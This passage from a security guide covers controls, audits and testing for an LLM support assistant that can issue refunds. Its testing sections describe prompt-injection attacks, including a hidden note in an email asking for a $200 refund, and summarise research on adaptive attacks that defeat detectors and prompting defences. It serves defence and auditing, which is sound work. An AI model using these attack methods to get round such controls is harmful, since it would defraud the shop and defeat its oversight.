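AISVS also contains requirements that an operator with a rented model cannot meet. The shop can't inspect the model's training data or retrain the model. When the project reorganised its logging requirements in June, it placed records of each dataset's history and of labelling work at Level 1, the baseline for every AI system. The shop can ask the supplier for these records, but the supplier may refuse. If the shop marks the requirements as "not applicable" instead, its report won't show that somebody ought to keep the records.

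This is partly a problem with how operators use the standard. AISVS also serves companies that train models, and OWASP recommends citing its requirements when evaluating suppliers. But the March draft's role column separates developers from verifiers, not suppliers from their customers, so each operator has to divide the requirements between itself and its suppliers.

The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix is more helpful here because it has separate guidance for each role. On independent audits, the *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* tells auditors to obtain outside reports on the supplier's security, such as a SOC 2 Type II report, and to confirm that these reports cover training environments and data pipelines. For companies that buy AI, the *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* recommends checking that contracts state the audit requirements for vendors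 and that policies show who is responsible for what. The guidance sometimes differs little between roles. On audit policies, for example, only one sentence is specific to application providers, and the rest is the same for every provider.

A SOC 2 report can show that a supplier followed its own security procedures for several months, but not how often the model follows injected instructions. The shop has to ask for that figure separately, for the exact model version it rents.

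*AI のセキュリティ確保のための技術的対策に係るガイドライン* (2026), a guideline from Japan's communications ministry, divides responsibility for securing language models between developers and the companies that provide services with them. Developers train the model to resist improper instructions. Service providers write protective system prompts and use guardrails to check inputs, outputs and outside data. Within a company, each requirement should likewise belong to whoever can change the component that has to meet it.

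### Eight requirements for the support assistant

The requirements below apply to the production assistant. Their numbers are suggestions for this shop.

| | Requirement | Acceptance test | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Logging | When the gateway forwards a model request, it MUST record the user, trace, model version, prompt version and token counts within one minute. | Send 1,000 test emails. At least 99.9% of the resulting model requests have complete records, and the gateway refuses a request that has no user identifier. | Platform team |
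| 2. Logging | Before the refund function pays, it MUST write the order, amount, policy version and decision to the audit log. | Disconnect the log and propose ten valid refunds. The service pays none of them, and all ten reach the staff queue. | Service team |
| 3. Monitoring | When refunds on one product reach 12 in an hour or 80 in a day, the service MUST hold further ones and alert the engineer on duty within five minutes. | Propose 13 valid refunds on one product, four minutes apart. The service pays 12 and holds the last, and the alert arrives in time. Repeat for the daily limit. | Service team |
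| 4. Monitoring | When more than 1% of emails in ten minutes have no detector verdict, the gateway MUST alert the engineer on duty within five minutes. | Delay the detector's answers beyond the time limit. The alert arrives in time, and refunds for unscreened emails wait. | Platform team |
| 5. Screening | When an email arrives, the detector MUST examine all its text before any refund. It MUST catch at least 60% of test attacks and flag at most 1% of genuine emails. | Run 500 attacks that the detector's developers have never had, and 10,000 genuine emails. Both results are within the limits. | Platform team |
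| 6. Screening | Before the supplier replaces the rented model version, it MUST give 30 days' notice and the new version's results on the injection tests named in the contract. | Compare the model versions in the log with the notices. Every change has a notice and results that arrived in time. | Model supplier |
| 7. Tool limits | When the model proposes a refund, the policy engine MUST refuse it unless the order belongs to the verified sender and the total refunded stays within the price paid. | Send the engine 200 improper proposals and 200 proper ones. It refuses all of the first group and allows all of the second. | Service team |
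| 8. Tool limits | When the engineer on duty revokes the refund credential, the payment system MUST reject the assistant's refunds within one minute, while article searches continue. | Hold an unannounced drill. After one minute a refund fails and a search succeeds, and the log shows who revoked the credential. | Platform team |

The two logging requirements have different limits on purpose. At a million model requests a day, the first requirement's 99.9% threshold allows 1,000 incomplete records. The shop can accept that only because the second requirement allows no payment without a record.

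The shop can accept a detector that catches only 60% of attacks because the policy engine limits the loss from a missed attack to the price of the order. The shop limits false alarms to 1% because of the staff available, who would spend nearly three hours a day checking genuine refunds at that rate.

The improper proposals in the seventh test should include a refund for another customer's order, a negative amount, and two refunds that arrive at the same moment. The March inventory also warns against systems that let someone approve one action and carry out another, so the tester should try reusing a staff approval for $9 on a $200 refund. The photo rule would be a separate requirement with its own test.

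A small shop may not be able to get its supplier to agree to the sixth requirement, because large suppliers seldom change their terms for one customer. The platform team is then responsible for a substitute. When a new model version appears in the log, the team MUST rerun the injection tests within one working day, and refunds go to staff until the tests pass. This is slower and costs more, but it depends only on records the shop already has.

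None of the eight covers false statements in a reply, so the shop also needs a requirement that safety warnings come from fixed text.

### A shared gateway as the default

The platform team can make compliance the easiest option. When a developer at the shop asks for access to a model, the team should supply a gateway address and no key for the supplier's API. The gateway logs every request, applies the detector and watches for missing verdicts, so the new service meets requirements 1, 4 and 5 as long as its developers send the right identifiers. They still have to write the rules for their own tools. A service that drafts product descriptions doesn't need refund checks, but one that can change prices needs its own limits.

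When the gateway is the default, the platform team can also see which services exist, because teams have to ask before calling a supplier directly. If the policy only recommended the gateway, teams could bypass it without telling anyone.

However, a bad rule on the gateway affects every service at once. The support assistant receives twelve requests a second, so a faulty update to its screening alone would affect about 7,000 requests in ten minutes. The platform team should apply each change to a small share of traffic first and keep the previous version ready to restore.

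### Observing before blocking

In observe-only mode, a control examines live traffic and records what it would have done. Over two weeks, the detector would score about 4.6 million emails. If it flagged 1% of them, staff could read a random sample of those 46,000 and learn which innocent phrases cause false alarms. They would still need the labelled test set to measure how many attacks the detector misses, because nobody knows which of the unflagged emails were hostile.

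The policy engine should not wait two weeks, because each day without it exposes the shop to $200 refunds on $9 orders. Its rules are exact, so engineers can test them on last quarter's refunds. The test would reveal honest refunds that the rules would wrongly block, such as one that exceeds the price paid because it includes return postage. Once the rules allow for those, the engine can start refusing refunds on its first day. Refused cases would go to staff, so a mistake would delay a customer by a few hours.

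The shop should set the condition for leaving observe-only mode before observation begins. For example, the detector starts holding refunds once it has flagged no more than 1% of genuine emails for 14 days in a row. Without such a condition, the first complaint about a false alarm becomes a reason to keep observing, and the detector can be listed as active on a dashboard for a year without stopping anything. Once the condition is met, the service can hold flagged refunds for a random 5% of customer accounts, then half, then all.

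### Exceptions that expire

Some requests for exceptions will be reasonable, such as when the marketing team wants to use a supplier's new speech feature that the gateway doesn't support yet. The record of the exception should name the service, the requirement, the reason, the approver, the temporary protection and the end date. In this example, the temporary protection could be a separate key with a low spending limit and no access to customer data. Someone other than the requester should approve the exception.

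Software should enforce the exception's end date. If the date is recorded only in a spreadsheet, the exception will probably continue after the people who remember it have left. This exception ends after 60 days, and the key should stop working then. The owner should get one warning two weeks before and another two days before. The key should expire on a weekday morning, when somebody is available to deal with the consequences.

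Engineers need a quicker way to switch off a control in an emergency. If the detector begins flagging every email after a faulty update, the engineer on duty should be able to switch it off for up to four hours without a manager's approval, with refunds held until staff can handle them. After four hours, the gateway switches the detector back on unless a second person has agreed to an extension.

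The platform team should review the list of exceptions every month. If several teams ask to bypass the gateway for the same feature, that is a good reason to add the feature. If one team asks for a third extension, either the requirement doesn't suit that service or nobody is doing the work to meet it. The owner should have to find out which before the key is renewed.

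## Testing the controls and auditing the evidence

Acceptance tests show that each of the shop's controls worked on the day of the test. Months later, somebody may have switched a control off, built a service that bypasses it or replaced the model it was tuned for. An auditor therefore has to check whether each control exists, whether it covers all the traffic and whether it works. Each answer needs its own evidence, because a detector can miss most attacks even if it examines every email, and testing its accuracy doesn't show whether every email reaches it.

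### Does the control exist?

The auditor can start from one requirement, such as the rule that no refund may exceed the order's price:

1. Ask the owner which component enforces the rule.
2. Read that component's settings on the production servers.
3. Compare the version there with the policy version in a refund record from the same hour.
4. Find out who can change the settings, and read the changes they have made since the last audit.

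A policy document can't show that a control works. Some products have a mode in which a check only logs what it finds and blocks nothing, and others accept settings for tools they can't inspect. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines, the audit of most logging controls starts with interviews, then moves on to documents and records. Interviews are useful mainly for comparison with the actual settings, because a team that describes a control differently from how it is configured probably hasn't looked at it for a while.

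### Does it cover all the traffic?

The shop can't find missing log entries by reading the log. It needs a second count from a system that its own engineers don't run, and the model supplier keeps one for billing. Over ten days, the supplier billed 10.42 million calls and the shop logged 10.11 million:

Unrecorded share = (10.42 − 10.11) ÷ 10.42 = 3.0%

That is 310,000 calls. The shop's first logging requirement allows 0.1% of records to be incomplete, or about 10,400 over this period, so the service fails with about 30 times the allowed number.

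OpenAI's usage records count model requests in each period and can group them by API key. Anthropic's *Get Messages Usage Report* also divides usage by period and can filter it by key. If a supplier's report gives only tokens, the shop can compare those with the token counts in its log. It should compare usage rather than costs, because cost reports may omit some charges. According to a 2025 version of Anthropic's documentation, for example, the cost report leaves out one service tier.

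| Usual cause of a gap | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The two periods don't match | The gap changes sign from day to day and nearly vanishes over a month | Use the same time zone for both counts |
| Retries | The gateway logs one request but sends it again after a timeout | Log every attempt |
| A key used outside the gateway | The calls belong to a key that the gateway doesn't hold | Revoke the key and move the service |
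| Batch jobs | The supplier's records mark the calls as batch work | Add the job's records to the log |
| Test systems | The calls belong to another project | Count that project separately |
| Checks that call a model | The gap matches the number of second-stage screenings | Log those calls too |
| Lost log entries | The gap grows at the busiest hours | Repair the log queue and alert on dropped entries |

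If a customer doesn't recognise some usage, OpenAI's *Reviewing API usage and costs* recommends checking the project and the period in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), then narrowing the search by key and model. OpenAI's *How to use the Usage API and Cost API* includes a filter that separates batch jobs from live calls.

Suppose the search shows that 180,000 of the missing calls were retries, 95,000 came from an old key in a marketing script, and 35,000 disappeared from the log on two busy mornings. The 35,000 lost calls deserve attention first because they may have led to refunds. The marketing script also needs fixing because its calls bypassed every check on the gateway, while the retries are mostly a record-keeping problem.

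Equal totals can also hide unlogged calls. If the gateway answers some repeated questions from stored replies, it logs requests that the supplier never receives, and 200,000 of those would offset 200,000 unlogged calls. The shop should therefore count only log entries that contain a supplier's response identifier, and compare them by key, model and hour.

The same method works for the other controls. Every refund in the payment system needs a policy decision in the log, with no missing entries allowed, and every email in the support mailbox needs a detector verdict.

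### Sending test injections through production

Matching counts show that records exist, but the shop also needs to know that the live controls respond to an attack. It can find out with a harmless one:

1. Create a test customer who has bought a $9 cable with the shop's own card. If every control fails, the $200 returns to the shop.
2. At a random time, send a complaint containing a hidden note that asks for $200, in wording that the detector normally catches.
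3. Confirm that no money moved, that the log contains the detector's score and the reason for the block, and that the case reached staff.
4. Send two more such emails from the same account. The alert for three flagged emails should reach the right people, and the service should switch off the account's refunds.
5. Send an honest complaint from another test account and confirm that the customer gets $9 back. Without this step, a service that refused every refund would pass.

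If the model ignores the note, it proposes no refund, and the test passes without testing the policy engine, the most important control. The tester should therefore also submit a $200 refund proposal for the test order directly to the live policy engine.

The service's code shouldn't be able to recognise the test accounts, or a developer could exempt them from the alerts. The staff on duty shouldn't know about the test, but one manager should, so that they can stop anyone from reporting the shop's own email to the police. Afterwards, the shop should remove the tests from its fraud statistics.

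A daily test of this kind will reveal a detector that has stopped working, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the detector would catch an attack with new wording.

### Static and adaptive testing

Measuring how well a control works requires many attacks, and the result depends on whether the attacker can adapt. In a static test, the tester chooses the attacks beforehand. In an adaptive test, the attacker observes how the defended service responds and revises the attack. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, which makes them useful for comparing two versions of the same service, but they can make a weak defence look strong.

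The best-known demonstration came in October 2025. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences of four kinds:

- Prompting: Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO, which adds an optimised safety prompt.
- Training: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.
- Detectors: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Hidden checks: Data Sentinel, which tests whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret, and MELON, which runs the agent again on a different task and looks for the same tool calls.

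RPO and Circuit Breakers address jailbreaks, in which users try to obtain harmful content, and the other ten address prompt injection.

In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposed a text, scored how close it came to the goal, kept the most promising versions and revised them. Some attacks used the model's internal values to calculate which tokens to change. Others trained an attacking model on its own scores, or had a model rewrite the best earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

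The table shows the results of the rewriting attack on agents that used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The median covers only scenarios where the attack succeeded.

| Defence | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Median queries needed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
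| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The other defences did no better. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for static attacks, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against StruQ and Circuit Breakers. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker could make the model perform a different task with over 80% accuracy.

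A 0% success rate for a static attack may also have little to do with the defence. On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, with or without a defence, so a vendor could have tested any of these products on that model and truthfully reported 0%. The adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence and in 47% to 81% with one. *AutoDojo* (2026) found the same problem on Claude Haiku 4.5, where the static attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time without a defence.

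Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that the prompting defences added no robustness is a little too strong. With Spotlighting, the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini fell from 75% to 47%. That is more than sampling error would explain in 80 scenarios, although the search itself gives different results from run to run. Spotlighting made practically no difference on the other three models.

People outperformed an automated search in 29 attack scenarios that both attempted. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The comparison is uneven because hundreds of people took part, and the best individual who attempted all 29 scenarios succeeded in 75%.

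The competition also shows that a success rate can mislead when it counts submissions. With PromptGuard, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it. The detector probably didn't help the attackers. The organisers rewarded the shortest working text, so anyone who had found one had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, which could raise the success rate.

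The attackers' software received the detector's score after each attempt, an advantage the shop's attackers may lack. The researchers also left out CaMeL and similar designs that fix the plan before reading untrusted text, because the attack couldn't have succeeded against them in most of the chosen scenarios. The study is strong evidence against relying on prompts, training or detectors alone, but it didn't test a policy engine like the shop's.

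*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to answering that question. An adaptive attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, but a filter in ordinary code that checked replies before delivery leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Code can find a known secret much more easily than a false safety warning, so this result supports the refund check more than it supports filters in general.

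### The June 2026 task-alignment study

Smaller models show the same gap between static and adaptive results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the most successful static attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive attack. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate across defences was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the adaptive rate was 11.5 percentage points higher than the static rate.

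Part of the increase may come from the choice of cases. The static rate covers 420 attacked cases, but the adaptive rate covers only a subset of 40 that the researchers call "vulnerable", because adaptive attacks take a lot of resources. If those 40 were easier to attack from the start, the adaptive rate would have been higher even without any learning. Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would separate the two effects.

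He and colleagues attribute the failures to defences that judge whether text looks like an attack, because an attacker can reword the text so that it doesn't. They instead trained a model to check whether each planned tool call follows from the user's task. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded against it less than 10% of the time. However, three successes in a set of 40 cases (7.5%) would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 18%.

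*PIArena* (2026) found that defences in general, not only detectors like those Liu tested, often fail on a new collection of attacks, so the shop should test with several collections. It should run static tests after every change and adaptive tests before launch and at least once a year. In the adaptive tests, all the controls should be on, and the attacker should try to get a refund larger than the order's price. Any attack that works can be added to the static set.

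### What to put in a test report

The example entries below are invented.

| Item | Why the reader needs it | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Influencing a reply is easier than moving money | Any refund above the order's price |
| Attacker's knowledge | Feedback from the detector makes an attack easier | Knows the refund policy and the detector's name, but not its scores |
| Query budget | More attempts produce more successes | 320 per scenario |
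| Versions | A new model can change every result | Exact model version, prompt 41, detector 7, policy 18 |
| Result without the defence | The model may be resisting the attack by itself | 31 of 100 scenarios |
| Result with the defence | A count is clearer than a rounded percentage | 0 of 100 scenarios |
| Harmless tasks completed | A service that does nothing resists every attack | 482 of 500, against 489 without the defence |
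| False positives | Each one delays a genuine customer | 74 of 10,000 emails |
| Sample size and unit | Emails, scenarios and repeated attempts aren't interchangeable | 100 scenarios, with one adaptive campaign each |
| Technical failures | A crashed test isn't a blocked attack | Six further runs timed out |

An attack success rate means little unless the number of attempts allowed is also reported. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of Claude Opus 4.5 in which the rate rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 63.0% with a hundred. They also recommend counting how often a defence requires human approval, since a service can look both safe and useful if staff are making all its decisions.

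A result reported only as "0%" is of little use, because one success in 250 tests also rounds to 0%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that without the number of tests and the rounding rule, a reader can't tell whether there were any successes. *PACE* (2026) is a better example. It gives its adaptive result as a count out of a total, with a 95% confidence interval, and lists technical failures separately. It moves a result out of the main table if more than 5% of the runs behind it failed this way.

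The report should also explain who or what decided that an attack had succeeded. In *Agentic Security* (2026), test software reported many successful jailbreaks, but most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. *Agentic Security* estimates that common phrase-matching scorers catch about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless replies. If 50 of 1,000 attacks succeeded, such a scorer would report 45 of them plus 285 false ones, turning a 5% success rate into 33%. For refunds, the shop can avoid this error by checking the payment record.

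The opposite mistake is to treat a broken attack as a strong defence. *RAISED* (2026) tested its defence with an adaptive attack tool, which made no progress against most of the combinations of model and defence. The paper could have reported this as near-perfect robustness, but it states that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limits its claims to static attacks. Running the attack tool against an undefended copy of the model first would show whether the tool works at all.

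### No successes in 300 tests

Suppose 300 test injections all fail. If each has the same independent probability p of succeeding, the probability that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate still consistent with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes that probability 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The true rate could therefore still be about 1%. Dividing three by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer.

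| Tests without a success | True rate could still be | Successes this allows in 1,000 similar emails |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

The limit assumes that the tests are independent, but testers often write a few attacks and reword each one many times, and the rewordings tend to succeed or fail together. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a standard correction, dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each attack and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the 300 emails were ten versions each of 30 attacks and ρ were 0.1, they would count as about 158 independent tests, and the limit would rise to roughly 1.9%.

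An adaptive campaign counts as a single test, however many queries it makes, because each attempt builds on the last. The 15,000 failed attacks on the output filter therefore don't put an upper bound of 3 ÷ 15,000, or 0.02%, on its failure rate. But one campaign by a capable attacker can be good evidence. In an example from Kaur, the attacker breaks 90% of weak defences and 10% of strong ones. A campaign therefore fails against 10% of weak defences and 90% of strong ones, so a failure divides the odds that the defence is weak by nine. If the attacker broke 85% of strong defences, a failure would divide those odds by only 1.5. This is another reason to test the attacker on defences of known quality.

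These calculations apply only to attacks like those in the test. Testing 3,000 English emails gives no upper bound on the success rate of an instruction embedded in a photo.

### What an auditor samples

A control can be well designed even if nobody ran it for half the year, so auditors assess its design and operation separately. An auditor can judge the design on a single date by checking whether the control would meet its requirement if it ran as described, but needs evidence from the whole period to judge its operation. A SOC 2 Type I report covers the design on a given date, while a Type II report also covers operation over several months.

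Suppose the detector was off for six days in a 91-day quarter. An auditor who examined one random day would have about a 7% chance of noticing, and examining 25 random days would raise that to 86%. A single query counting the detector's verdicts for each day would reveal all six.

The auditor should choose the sample, and take it from a system that the team under audit doesn't control.

| Sample | Where to get the list | What to check |
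|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Payment system | The policy engine allowed the refund before payment, under the rules then in force |
| Alerts | Alerting system | Somebody read the alert in time and recorded what they did |
| Staff approvals | Approval records | The approver had the authority and saw the exact amount |
| Changes to prompts, rules and thresholds | Code history | Approval and test results are older than the release |
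| Exceptions | Active keys and settings | Each has an approver, and stopped working on its end date |
| Earlier audit findings | Previous report | The repair is in production, and somebody tested it |

The auditor should trace some refunds from the payment system to the log to find missing records, and others from the log to the payment system to find false ones. The Cloud Security Alliance also recommends sampling complete request-and-response cycles, which would expose a log that records the email but not the reply.

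If an auditor checks 60 refunds and finds no errors, the same arithmetic as for test injections shows that the error rate could still be almost 5%, or about 150,000 of the shop's three million refunds in a quarter. When a rule has an exact answer, the auditor should have software check all three million. People's time is better used on questions that need judgement, such as whether staff responded sensibly to an alert.

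Operators that buy a finished assistant also need their own evidence. In its guidance for AI customers, the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to confirm that the operator doesn't rely only on its suppliers' audits. A supplier's auditor can't tell whether the operator gave the assistant the right permissions.

### When to test again

A test result applies to one combination of model, prompt, tools and detector. The Alliance's guidelines call for new or updated assessments after significant changes, and its guidance for customers specifically mentions suppliers' model updates.

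| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model version | Static attacks and harmless tasks before release, then an adaptive test |
| New system prompt | Static attacks and harmless tasks |
| New tool, or a new argument for an old one | Permissions, policy rules and an adaptive test aimed at that tool |
| New detector or threshold | Missed attacks, false positives and delay |
| New source of text, such as photos | Coverage, and attacks through that source |
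| No change for a year | An adaptive test with the strongest attacker available |

The last row is necessary because attackers improve even when the service doesn't change, as the agent-swarm study showed. But a small edit to a prompt shouldn't require a month of testing, or teams will stop reporting their edits. An automated static test run overnight is enough for most small edits.

### Signs of paper compliance

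Some organisations have all the documents and few of the controls. An auditor should look more closely on finding any of these:

- The dashboard reports 100% logging coverage because it divides logged calls by logged calls.
- The detector has recorded no timeouts and no false positives in six months, which suggests that nobody records them.
- Staff closed 400 alerts within the same minute, or approve every refund within two seconds.
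- The test report gives no model version, or names a model that the service stopped using in the spring.
- All the screenshots date from the week before the audit.
- The exceptions all have end dates, and somebody extended every one of them on the same afternoon.
- The team can produce a complete trace for the refund it prepared, but not for one that the auditor picks.

The last of these takes only a few minutes to check. The auditor picks a refund from the payment system, perhaps one paid at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and asks for the email, the model's proposal, the policy decision and the name of anyone who approved the refund.
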